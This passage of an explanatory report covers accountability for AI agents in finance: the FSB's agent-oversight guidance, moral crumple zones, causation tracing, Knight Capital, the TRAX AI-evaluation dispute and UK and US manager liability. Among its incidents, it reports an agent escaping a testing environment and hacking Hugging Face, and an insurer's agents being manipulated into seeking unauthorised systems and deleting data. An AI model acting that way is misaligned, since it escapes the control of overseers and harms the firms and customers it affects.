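The June draft already suggested approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value, and human approval for high-risk steps and steps outside the agent's original scope. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* highlighted the draft's warning that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly.

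More than 100 organisations and individuals, from JPMorgan Chase and Visa to small consultancies, appear on the FSB's list of respondents. The final version came out on 15 October. It contains 12 practices, which remain voluntary, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that firms may adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to risk. The main changes to human oversight of agents were these:

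| Subject | June draft | October final version |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight should suit the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use | More intensive human oversight "will be critical" |
| When an agent needs approval | Examples, such as transactions above a certain value | Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers |
| Comparison with staff | Adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Removed; firms should recognise that agents do not reason like humans |

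According to CNA, the FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in the technology, and the distinct risks and controls involved. In July, between the draft and the final report, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The final report gives a less dramatic example from finance. A large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

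The change to triggers is partly a change in emphasis, since the draft already included examples of them. It still helps examiners, who can ask for the list of triggers and test whether the agent stops at each one, which is much easier than testing for "appropriate oversight".

### The dispute over "synthetic employees"

The practical argument for comparing agents with employees is that banks already know how to give a new employee a manager, a defined job and limited access, and how to withdraw that access when the person leaves. The lender described earlier, whose agents had permissions that no job justified, might have avoided the problem by writing them a job description. The draft suggested this approach, which would use existing departments and procedures, for firms whose use of agents was growing.

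JPMorgan Chase accepted that some controls on agents resemble those on employees but objected to the label. It wanted firms to focus on the capabilities they need, such as attributing an action to an agent, and to keep a human owner accountable. UK Finance, which represents banks and other financial firms, called the idea a useful reference point but asked the FSB to make clear that it was offering an illustration, not an approach it expected firms to follow. A looser text would have given both some freedom, but JPMorgan Chase's objection is still sound.

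Readers have to infer the FSB's reason for dropping the phrase mainly from what replaced it. The final version warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". It adds that their actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

A manager who has watched an employee handle payments well for six months can reasonably check less often, but the same record from an agent is weaker evidence if its supplier replaced the model last week. The threat of dismissal does not deter an agent, and one misunderstanding can affect thousands of payments within hours. Comparing agents to employees could also encourage managers to blame the agent as they might blame a junior colleague, although an agent cannot answer to a regulator or repay a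 customer.

Banks lose little by dropping the phrase, because they can still give each agent the identifier, owner and restricted access that JPMorgan Chase recommends.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had limited control over it is often held responsible. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

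She starts from the premise that automation spreads control among designers, managers, software and operators, while legal and public judgments still tend to focus on one person's mistake. The operator is the easiest person to identify, having been closest to the failure and often the last to touch the controls, so blame can fall on them without anyone planning it.

Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misjudged the state of the reactor. A light on their panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. She also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take over suddenly in confusing conditions, and made errors. In both cases, the design of the system had made the operators' mistakes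 more likely.

A payments clerk who must approve 400 agent proposals in a shift with seven working hours has 63 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, the clerk can check 140 and must approve the other 260 with little or no checking. A bad proposal therefore has a 65% chance of not being properly checked. If one of those 260 sends £48,000 to a fraudster, the record will still show the clerk's name and the time of approval.

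The clerk fits Elish's description closely. Someone else chose the agent, designed the screen and decided how many proposals one person should handle. The clerk could refuse any single payment, but could not give all 400 the attention they needed. Disciplining the clerk would not reduce the number of payments the next clerk has to review.

An approver can still be at fault under Elish's argument. If the screen had shown a clear warning about the changed account, and the clerk had ten minutes and no pressure to hurry, approving the payment without looking would be a personal failure. Responsibility depends on what the clerk could realistically have noticed and done.

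This also supports the best reply to Elish, that an institution can design approval duties to be fair. The bank could use triggers to cut the clerk's queue from 400 proposals to 60, leaving seven minutes for each. It could give the clerk a direct way to stop the agent, and hold any proposal that nobody has examined by the end of the shift instead of releasing it. The last change is the most demanding, because it makes late payments the bank's problem and gives managers a reason to hire another reviewer.

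The reply works only if the bank bears those costs. Approval by an overworked clerk is cheap and produces a reassuring record, so a bank has some incentive to keep the arrangement. An investigator should therefore check how long the clerk had the proposal open, how many others were waiting and whether anyone had asked for more staff. The FSB's draft states that institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring. MSP Advisory objected that the draft doesn't specify which named individual is accountable. In this case, whoever set the quota of 400 has more to explain than the clerk.

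## Tracing harm to an action and putting it right

To find out whether the clerk, the quota or the AI agent caused a £48,000 loss, an investigator has to establish the order of events, how each led to the next, and what would have happened otherwise. Good records can settle the order. The other two require judgement about events that never took place, so people can disagree about them even when the records are complete.

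### Sequence, cause and the alternative

In the invoice fraud, a forged email arrived, the agent edited the supplier register, a manager approved the payment and the agent sent it. The timestamps rule out some explanations, since an edit made after the payment could not have misdirected it. But they don't prove a cause, because the agent may also have read forty emails that morning that had nothing to do with the loss.

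An event is usually treated as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it, which is known as the but-for test. Without the edit, the money would have gone to the contractor. Without the email, the agent would probably not have made the edit, and without the manager's approval it would not have made the payment. The IT department's decision to give the agent a login that could edit the register also counts as a cause under this test. The test rules out irrelevant events, but it does not rank the remaining causes or show who should be accountable for them.

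The result also depends on what the investigator imagines happening instead of the event. The payment would have stopped if the manager had refused approval, but the agent would have paid anyway if the bank had never required it. The approval is absent in both scenarios, so investigators should state which one they used when they report a cause.

An investigator can sometimes test what an AI agent would have done otherwise by rerunning it with one input changed. If the agent edited the register in 47 of 50 runs with the forged email and in none of 50 without it, the bank would have strong evidence that the email prompted the edit. The test works only if the bank can still run the same model with the same instructions and tools.

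### When several suppliers each contribute a step

The but-for test can fail when two errors combine. For example, a lender might refuse anyone who scores below 600, using one supplier's data on applicants' debts and another supplier's scoring model. An applicant should have scored 615, but both suppliers made errors that lowered the score.

| | Each error costs 10 points | Each error costs 20 points |
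|---|---|---|
| Both errors present | 595: refused | 575: refused |
| Only the data corrected | 605: approved | 595: refused |
| Only the model corrected | 605: approved | 595: refused |
| Both corrected | 615: approved | 615: approved |

With the smaller errors, the applicant would have got the loan if either one had been corrected, so each supplier's error caused the refusal. With the larger errors, correcting only one would still have left the applicant without the loan, so each supplier can argue that its own mistake made no difference. To answer that argument, the lender has to test the errors together as well as separately, which requires evidence from both suppliers.

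Errors are also hard to trace when agents pass work to one another. One agent might leave out a certificate when summarising a bid, and a second agent might then reject the bid because the certificate is missing. The second agent's log would show that it applied the rule correctly to the information it received. An investigator would find the error only by comparing the summary with the original bid.

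Even the order of events may be uncertain. One supplier's log might record a data change at 10:14:02 and another's might record the decision at 10:14:03. If their clocks can differ by two seconds, the decision may have come first. A shared case number and a counter that increases at each handover would let the lender match the log entries and order them without relying on the clocks.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

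*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is the fullest public reconstruction of automated actions in finance. It concerns ordinary software that followed fixed instructions, not AI. Engineers could work through the code, which made the events easier to trace than an AI agent's choices would be.

Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US stock trading. Its router, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded so that it would stop once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router without testing whether Power Peg would still stop.

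Seven years later, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August 2012. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing it on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers.

On the morning of the launch, an internal system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30 that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

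After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders, resulting in more than 4 million trades. Knight stayed connected to the market while its staff looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

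Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

| Link in the chain | What the SEC documented | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolete code | Knight moved the counter in 2005 and left Power Peg on the servers | A retest after the change |
| Installation | One of eight servers did not receive the new code | A second technician's check |
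| Early warning | 97 emails before the market opened | A procedure for monitoring such messages |
| Repeated orders | The router ignored the fact that it had already filled the customers' orders | A comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Growing exposure | Senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit | An automatic block on orders when the firm reached a limit |
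| Attempted repair | Removing the new code made the problem worse | Guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

The SEC documented nearly every link in the causal chain, although its order does not explain why the technician missed the server. The order is appropriately cautious in finding that a second check "could have" identified the missed server and averted the events, since a second technician might have missed it too. An automatic limit would have been a more dependable safeguard because it would have restricted the loss whatever had caused the trading orders.

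The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Lacking those controls was itself a violation, so the SEC did not need to prove which missing control caused the loss. Knight also broke the rules on selling shares it did not own, because it did not mark those orders as short sales and had neither borrowed the shares nor made sure it could borrow them. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, agreed to hire an independent consultant and paid $12 million (SEC, 2013). This was the first case under the rule, and the penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost from the mistake.

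The harm to other investors is much harder to calculate. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some investors got worse prices as a result and others got better ones. To work out how much an investor lost, an investigator would have to estimate what the stock's price would have been without Knight's orders.

### The reasons a US lender must give

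Someone refused credit in the United States has a right to a partial explanation. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

"Income insufficient for the amount requested" is a specific reason, but "you did not meet our internal standards" and "your credit score was too low" are not, because neither identifies what counted against the applicant. The lender must also give the reasons it actually used. It need not explain how a factor affected the decision, but it cannot leave out a principal reason because the applicant might find it surprising.

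For a points-based scoring system, the regulation's official commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. An invented example has a pass mark of 200:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Debt relative to income | 35 | 55 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 35 | 5 |
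| Length of credit history | 50 | 42 | None |
| Total | 155 | 202 | |

The lender would list payment history first and debt second, but neither would pass the but-for test alone. An average payment history would have raised the total to 185, which is still a refusal, while average figures for both would have raised it to 205, enough for approval. A notice can therefore be accurate without telling the applicant what would have secured the loan.

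In a complex AI model, the effect of one factor may depend on several others, so two reasonable methods of explaining the same refusal can produce different principal reasons. A notice written by a language model may also give a reason that had little to do with the score.

The lender must keep the application, the information it used and the notice for 25 months after notifying a consumer, or 12 months for most small-business applications. It must keep them longer if it knows an agency is investigating. Applicants may have up to five years to sue, so a lender that deletes its files as soon as the regulation allows could have to defend a refusal it can no longer reconstruct. A prudent lender would keep the model version and the factor scores with the notice.

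In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The following year, it warned them against choosing the nearest item from a sample checklist if it did not reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew some of its guidance on the subject in 2025, as part of a much larger withdrawal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, but lenders now have less official help in deciding how specific to be.

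In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI underwriting model for unfair outcomes. The model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which the state said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The state also objected to automatic refusals based on immigration status and to the company's refusal notices. Earnest agreed to adopt written policies for its AI models, test the models for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the model had caused the alleged discrimination.

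### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

A bank can restore an edited supplier record from its log in minutes. It can recover a payment only if the money is still in the recipient's account or the recipient is willing to return it. It can approve a mortgage a month after refusing it, but by then someone else may have bought the house.

When an agent goes wrong, the bank should stop it before trying to repair it. Knight Capital tried to repair its system first and spread the fault to seven more servers. For a payments agent, stopping means revoking its login, cancelling its unused approvals and holding any queued payments. Staff should preserve the agent's instructions and stored data, since a restart may erase evidence of the cause. The bank also needs people who can take over urgent work such as payroll, so that employees are still paid if the agent is suspended.

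The bank then has to find everyone the fault affected, including people who haven't noticed. If an agent wrongly charged 4,000 customers a £25 late fee and 60 complained, refunding only those 60 would return £1,500 and leave £98,500 unrefunded. In the United Kingdom, the FCA's Consumer Duty requires a firm that finds it has caused retail customers foreseeable harm to take appropriate action, whether or not the customers complain. That action can include compensation.

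Refunding the £25 fee may not be enough. If the fee pushed the customer into an overdraft that cost another £8, the customer has lost £33. The bank may also need to correct a missed payment recorded on the customer's credit file. The aim is to put the customer in the position they would have been in without the error, so the bank has to work out what would otherwise have happened, as the original investigation did.

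### Reporting failures and near misses

The FCA plans to extend incident reporting to AI failures and near misses. Reports that cover only outages would miss an agent that keeps running but wrongly refuses applicants.

A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not, perhaps because a person or another control caught it. If someone at Knight had read one of the 97 emails and repaired the eighth server before 9:30, the firm would have had a near miss. It might then have discovered, at almost no cost, that nobody checked installations and that its router lacked adequate limits.

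A useful incident report would explain how the firm fixed the system that failed and identify which other systems lack the same control. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live prices. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC found that it had not considered whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

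The FCA will find it difficult to decide which blocked actions firms should report. A control program might refuse hundreds of harmless mistakes a day, and reporting them all would make the serious ones hard to find. A sensible threshold would be to report only attempts that would have caused serious harm if the last remaining control had failed. That would include an agent's attempt to redirect a supplier's payments, but not an attempt to open a missing file. Firms will need to keep records of the actions their controls refuse in order to report these attempts.

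### How a losing bidder challenges an award

In US federal procurement, a losing bidder can protest to the agency, to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or to the Court of Federal Claims. GAO normally decides within 100 days, and a prompt protest there usually pauses the contract. GAO recommends a remedy, but the court can order one.

The protester must show both a mistake and prejudice, which means that it would have had a substantial chance of winning but for the mistake. This is easier than proving that it would have won. In the earlier example, Firm A beat Firm B by 0.2 points, so an AI error that added one quality point to Firm A's score, worth 0.6 in the total, would clearly matter. If Firm A had won by five points, the same error would probably not help Firm B's protest.

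Many protests fail at this stage. *Judge Rejects Protest Over $152M Military Scrap Sale* (Setty, 2026) reports that the court found the Defense Logistics Agency's evaluation irrational but denied the protest because the bidder had not shown prejudice. A protester must also ask for the right remedy. According to Bloomberg Law's *Solute’s $103 Million Navy Award Stands Despite Evaluation Flaw* (2026), Noblis proved that the Navy had erred, but the contract went ahead because the company had not specifically asked for an injunction.

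The evidence comes mainly from the agency, because the U.S. Court of Federal Claims reviews an award on the administrative record that the agency presents. The record should contain the material that officials considered, and the agency can lose if the record does not explain the evaluation. Perry (2026), in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*, describes a January 2026 decision that blocked an Army order because the Army had not explained its evaluation well enough for a court to review it. GAO upheld a protest by Amentum partly because of poor documentation, according to SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency’s Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation*.

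A bidder who successfully protests a contract award usually wins a new evaluation rather than the contract. LAW.co's case summary *General Dynamics Information Technology, Inc. v. United States* (2026) reports that the court found officials had used inconsistent labour-hour figures to assess the winning bid. The court gave the agency 45 days to reassess that part of the bid with correct figures and choose again. A court could order the same remedy for a faulty AI score, even if nobody could explain why the model had produced it.

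### The AI reports on the White Sands bids

The main decided case on AI evaluation concerns an Army contract for support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. TRAX International bid about $420.0 million and Southwest Range Services about $449.4 million. The Army chose Southwest Range because it judged the technical advantages worth the extra $29.4 million.

TRAX protested to GAO, and the Army conceded that it had mistakenly assigned one weakness to TRAX's proposal. GAO still denied the protest in *TRAX International Corporation* (2026). The official who chose the winner had not relied on that weakness when comparing the proposals, and the weakness fell under the less important of two technical subfactors. The decision does not mention AI.

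TRAX then sued in the Court of Federal Claims. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026), TRAX alleged that AI had hallucinated the mistaken weakness and invented references to its proposal, and that nobody on the evaluation board had checked them.

An Army analyst ran all three proposals through an AI platform called FAST TRACK to test whether the Army could use it in future competitions. National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny* reports that the government at first said the evaluation board had seen only one of the AI reports and found it unusable. Later declarations showed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had gone to the contracting officer and two board members.

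The court ruled that all three reports belonged in the record because they assessed the actual bids, the Army had probably generated them during the evaluation, and officials involved in the decision had received them. The officials only had to have considered the reports, not relied on them. An agency therefore cannot keep an AI score out of the record merely by calling it a test or saying it was unhelpful.

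Once the court had the reports, it could compare them with the Army's evaluation. Several passages about the third bidder matched the AI report almost sentence for sentence. But the passages about TRAX and Southwest Range had little overlap, and TRAX could not trace any error in the findings it challenged to the AI. The court rejected TRAX's challenge in a decision publicly reissued on 22 September 2026. The copying suggests that the AI influenced the Army's evaluation, but it did not show that the AI had harmed TRAX.

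National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail* notes that the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the official who selects the winner to exercise and document independent judgment. If evaluators adopted AI scores they could not explain, a bidder might challenge the award on that ground, even if the AI had not caused a specific error. The bidder would still have to show prejudice.

On 5 October, the court sought more information about the government's declarations on its AI use in the TRAX case. Three days later, *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that a judge of the same court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not face sanctions for misrepresenting the Army's use of AI to evaluate proposals. The order very probably concerns the TRAX case.

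Most bidders will know less than TRAX did. Salient CRGT alleged that a Defense Department agency had used AI in place of human evaluators, but GAO treated the claim as abandoned. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* suggests that the company lacked the information to support it. In a Washington Technology op-ed, David Timm, a partner at the firm, raised the concern that few civilian agencies report AI in bid evaluation as "high-impact", the category that triggers extra safeguards under M-25-21. Without that reporting, bidders may not know what to ask for. In the debriefing after an award, they can ask whether the agency used AI to generate reports on their proposals and who received them.

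Sometimes an agency may have no AI report left to produce. Burr & Forman found a US Special Operations Command solicitation that allowed an AI tool to highlight the strengths, weaknesses and risks of proposals, but the tool's reports are "not saved". The TRAX ruling does not require agencies to preserve every AI analysis. But an agency that discards a report its evaluators have read loses its best evidence that they found and corrected the tool's mistakes.

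## Who is held responsible: the institution, the manager or the supplier

A court can order an agency to evaluate bids again without deciding who was to blame for the first evaluation. But a regulator that wants to penalise someone for harm an AI agent caused has to decide who is to blame, and some philosophers doubt that there is always an answer.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

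1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee, at least broadly, how it will behave.
2. The makers of a learning machine do not write the rules it acts on. The machine forms them from experience and may go on changing them in use.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore control or foresee its particular actions.
4. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

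The premise about control and foresight matches ordinary judgement. Few people would blame a driver whose brakes failed without warning a day after a proper service. Conventional machines rarely leave a gap in responsibility, because the operator is responsible for misusing the machine and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not work as the manual describes. But nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that learns. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility would fail.

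The language models behind today's agents usually do not change between releases, but nobody wrote their rules. In the invoice fraud, no one at the bank or the supplier could have predicted that the agent would treat that particular email as genuine.

Someone can be responsible for an agent's actions even if nobody could predict them. A ferry company cannot predict which passenger will slip, but it knows that somebody will, so it has to fit railings. The bank could foresee that fraudsters would send forged emails and that some would deceive the agent. It could not control how the agent read the email, but it did control whether the agent's login could edit the supplier register. The people who deployed the agent are therefore responsible for its access and limits. A gap in responsibility remains only for failures that nobody had reason to expect and that sensible limits would not have stopped.

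Regulated institutions also assign responsibility by role before anything goes wrong. A bank is responsible for its business as a condition of its licence, so it may owe a customer a refund even when no individual was at fault. This works less well for punishing people, because naming a manager in advance does not give them control or foresight. A manager punished for something they could not have known would be in much the same position as the overworked clerk in Elish's crumple zone. The UK tries to avoid this by penalising managers only if they failed to take reasonable steps, so much depends on how "reasonable steps" is interpreted.

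### How the UK holds senior managers to account

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016. In *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good*, Hickman (2022) describes it as a shift from collective responsibility towards the individual accountability that was lacking after the 2007–08 financial crisis.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business they answer for. A regulator must approve most senior managers before they start the job. The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff who could cause significant harm, and the firm itself must confirm each year that they are fit for their roles.

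Under the duty of responsibility, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness, can act against a senior manager if:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the breach happened in the part of the business for which the manager was responsible;
- the manager did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent or stop it.

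The regulator has to prove that the manager failed. It can also act under separate conduct rules, which require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their business effectively. Penalties include fines and bans.

One of the closest precedents for an AI failure involved ordinary software. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new platform run by SABIS, an IT company in the same banking group. Many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. In 2022, the FCA and PRA fined TSB, rather than SABIS, £48.65 million. In 2023, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised SABIS properly, and had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready.

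Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm that advises financial companies, thinks past enforcement cases of this kind help set the standard for AI. A manager should consider what the tool is for, understand what it depends on, check how their company tested it, approve it carefully and monitor its performance.

### One agent, three managers

An AI agent may work across several managers' areas in a few seconds. Suppose a lender uses one to deal with borrowers who miss payments. A customer writes that she has lost her job after a stroke. The agent records the job loss but not the illness, offers her a standard repayment plan, and adds charges when she misses two instalments.

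| Manager's area | What the agent did there | What a regulator might ask this manager |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Left the illness out of the customer's record | Did anyone test whether the agent notices signs of vulnerability? |
| Lending | Offered a plan that met the policy for unemployed borrowers | Did anyone check that the agent had the full facts before it made an offer? |
| Collections | Added charges after two missed instalments | Did a rise in missed instalments lead to a review? |

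The lending and collections managers can say that the agent followed their policies. The customer service manager probably has the most to explain, because the error began in customer service. But if the collections manager had seen failed plans double over three months and done nothing, that manager would also have to account for that.

The managers could also try to shift responsibility to the chief operations officer, who normally answers for technology, or to the chief risk officer. Addleshaw Goddard thinks this is unlikely to excuse them, since each senior manager may have to answer for the use of AI in their own area. The FCA and PRA have declined to create a separate senior manager role for AI.

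A sensible lender would make one manager responsible for the whole process, including the handovers, and record this in that manager's statement of responsibilities. The other two would keep their own duties. If nobody had overall responsibility, each manager might take reasonable steps in their own area without anyone checking whether information about the illness had reached the lending decision.

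### When a tool is better on average and terrible for some

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a harder case. A senior manager approves an AI tool that tested well, despite advice that limits in the technology might make it behave unexpectedly in some cases. The manager's firm adds imperfect safeguards. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days, and in 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before. In the other 5% it fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the present regime.

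Whether the manager is held responsible probably depends more on what they did after the launch than on their approval of the tool. If the tool decides 400 cases a day, it fails 20 customers a day. A manager whose reports include a sample of checked outcomes might stop it after five working days, when it has harmed 100 people. If the reports show only average waiting times, the tool will look like a success, and after 60 working days it will have harmed 1,200. The warning before launch gave the manager a reason to ask for reports that include checked outcomes and to decide in advance at what failure rate to stop the tool.

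The accountable manager would need evidence of their decisions. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* warns that a firm may be able to name that manager but not show what they knew or challenged. The approval file should include the questions the manager asked and the answers, as well as the signature.

### Parliament's complaint about unclear rules

On 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The MPs criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that they wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much senior managers need to understand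 the systems they oversee.

The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services* recounts the main disagreement. Innovate Finance, a trade association, argued that unexplainable AI models conflict directly with a regime under which managers are expected to show they understand and control risks. David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, replied that "I did not understand it" is no defence, because managers should understand either what they are deploying or what they are trying to achieve.

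Geale's alternative gives managers a duty they can meet. A manager can know what a lending model should accomplish, how often it errs, whom the errors affect and how to switch it off, without being able to trace its calculations. His argument is less convincing when a supplier does not share the test results. The committee concluded that firms had "little practical clarity" about how existing rules apply to AI.

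Firms have not generally asked for the regime to be weakened. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023) records that respondents to an earlier consultation considered it sufficient for AI risks. By 2026 firms wanted to know how to comply with it, but they disagreed about how much official help to request. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some of the industry body's members wanted worked examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

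### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of the FCA's executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. His report, which the FCA published on 6 July 2026, makes seven recommendations, listed in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026).

Mills describes five roles for a person working with AI: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator uses AI as a tool on demand, while an observer monitors results as the AI acts continuously within preset limits. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that he found the senior managers regime still works well for the operator, collaborator and consultant roles. The regime becomes harder to apply as people move towards observing. According to Freshfields' *From assistant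 to decision-maker* (2026), Mills acknowledges that opaque decisions and models whose behaviour drifts could make it harder to identify who was actually responsible, and harder for managers to show that they had meaningful control.

He nevertheless defends personal accountability. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) quotes his argument that it could deter firms in a technological arms race from pursuing growth at all costs and treating sanctions as "a priced risk rather than a constraint". A bank that expects £30 million of extra profit from launching an AI agent early, and a £10 million fine if it goes wrong, may decide to launch. A manager who could be banned from the industry has a reason to object. Fear of a ban might lead a manager to refuse a useful system, so the deterrent works best when managers know what standard they have to meet.

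Mills recommends that the FCA clarify how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps, but does not define those steps himself. CMS, in *The Mills Review*, does not expect the coming reforms of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime to fill the gap. The reforms aim instead to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*.

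### What the FCA told firms in October

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026), this followed a commitment the FCA made in March in response to the Treasury Committee. The FCA's publication contains 20 short case studies and covers AI that a firm builds, buys, gets as part of another product or gives to staff to support their decisions.

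In one case study, a firm built a product around a single AI model and had to redesign the product when the model was retired. Another firm designed its service not to depend on one provider, which gave it more options for responding to a supplier's problems, according to National Law Review. The FCA also found firms that had accepted vendors' assurances without testing them, similar to the conduct the PRA had penalised at TSB.

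*FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) describes a third firm that set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment. Such a panel can help a manager show that somebody challenged the proposal. The manager remains responsible, however, and ignoring the panel's objections would leave a record damaging to the manager.

The publication is fairly helpful on how much managers must understand. Mondaq reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take responsibility for the risks from the design stage. They need not be experts in every technical detail, but they must know enough to oversee and challenge the use of AI in their area. The FCA creates no new requirements, and following the examples gives a manager useful evidence but does not guarantee protection from enforcement. This answers only part of the committee's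 request. The manager in Addleshaw Goddard's case would still not know whether a 5% rate of serious failure was acceptable, or how soon the monitoring should have revealed it.

### The narrower American approach

US bank regulators mainly hold the institution accountable. Federal law has no general equivalent of the UK's statement of responsibilities or its duty of responsibility. Regulators can fine or ban individuals, but they normally have to connect the person to a violation, an unsafe practice or a breach of duty. A ban also requires personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety and soundness.

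Senior executives can still face severe penalties. In 2020, John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty over the bank's sales practices, which had led staff to open accounts without customers' permission. But a manager who approved an AI agent in good faith and monitored it poorly would be harder to penalize in the United States than in the United Kingdom.

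The main exceptions arise where an executive must personally certify something.

| Requirement | Who certifies | How an AI agent could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for public companies' financial reports | Chief executive and chief financial officer | An agent posts false entries that the company's controls miss |
| SEC market access rule, for brokers | Chief executive, every year | A trading agent can exceed the firm's limits |
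| New York's cybersecurity regulation, for firms the state's financial regulator supervises | Highest-ranking executive and head of information security, every year | An agent's login has access it does not need |

An executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report under Sarbanes-Oxley risks up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the certification was wilful. An honest mistake is not a crime under that provision. Many companies therefore ask lower-level managers to sign supporting certificates, which pass information up to the executive and may give the executive a defence.

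Regulators do not always bring a case against the person who signed a defective certification. In the Knight Capital case, the SEC found that the chief executive's 2012 certification did not meet the market access rule, but it penalised only the firm. Private executives are also better protected than the government's certifying officers, who may have to repay money themselves.

### What a contract can move to the supplier

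A regulator questioning a bank about an AI failure may have no authority over the model's supplier, even if the supplier caused the failure. The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026) states that the FCA is not responsible for wider oversight of AI or model providers. The contract between the bank and its supplier mostly determines how responsibility is divided between them.

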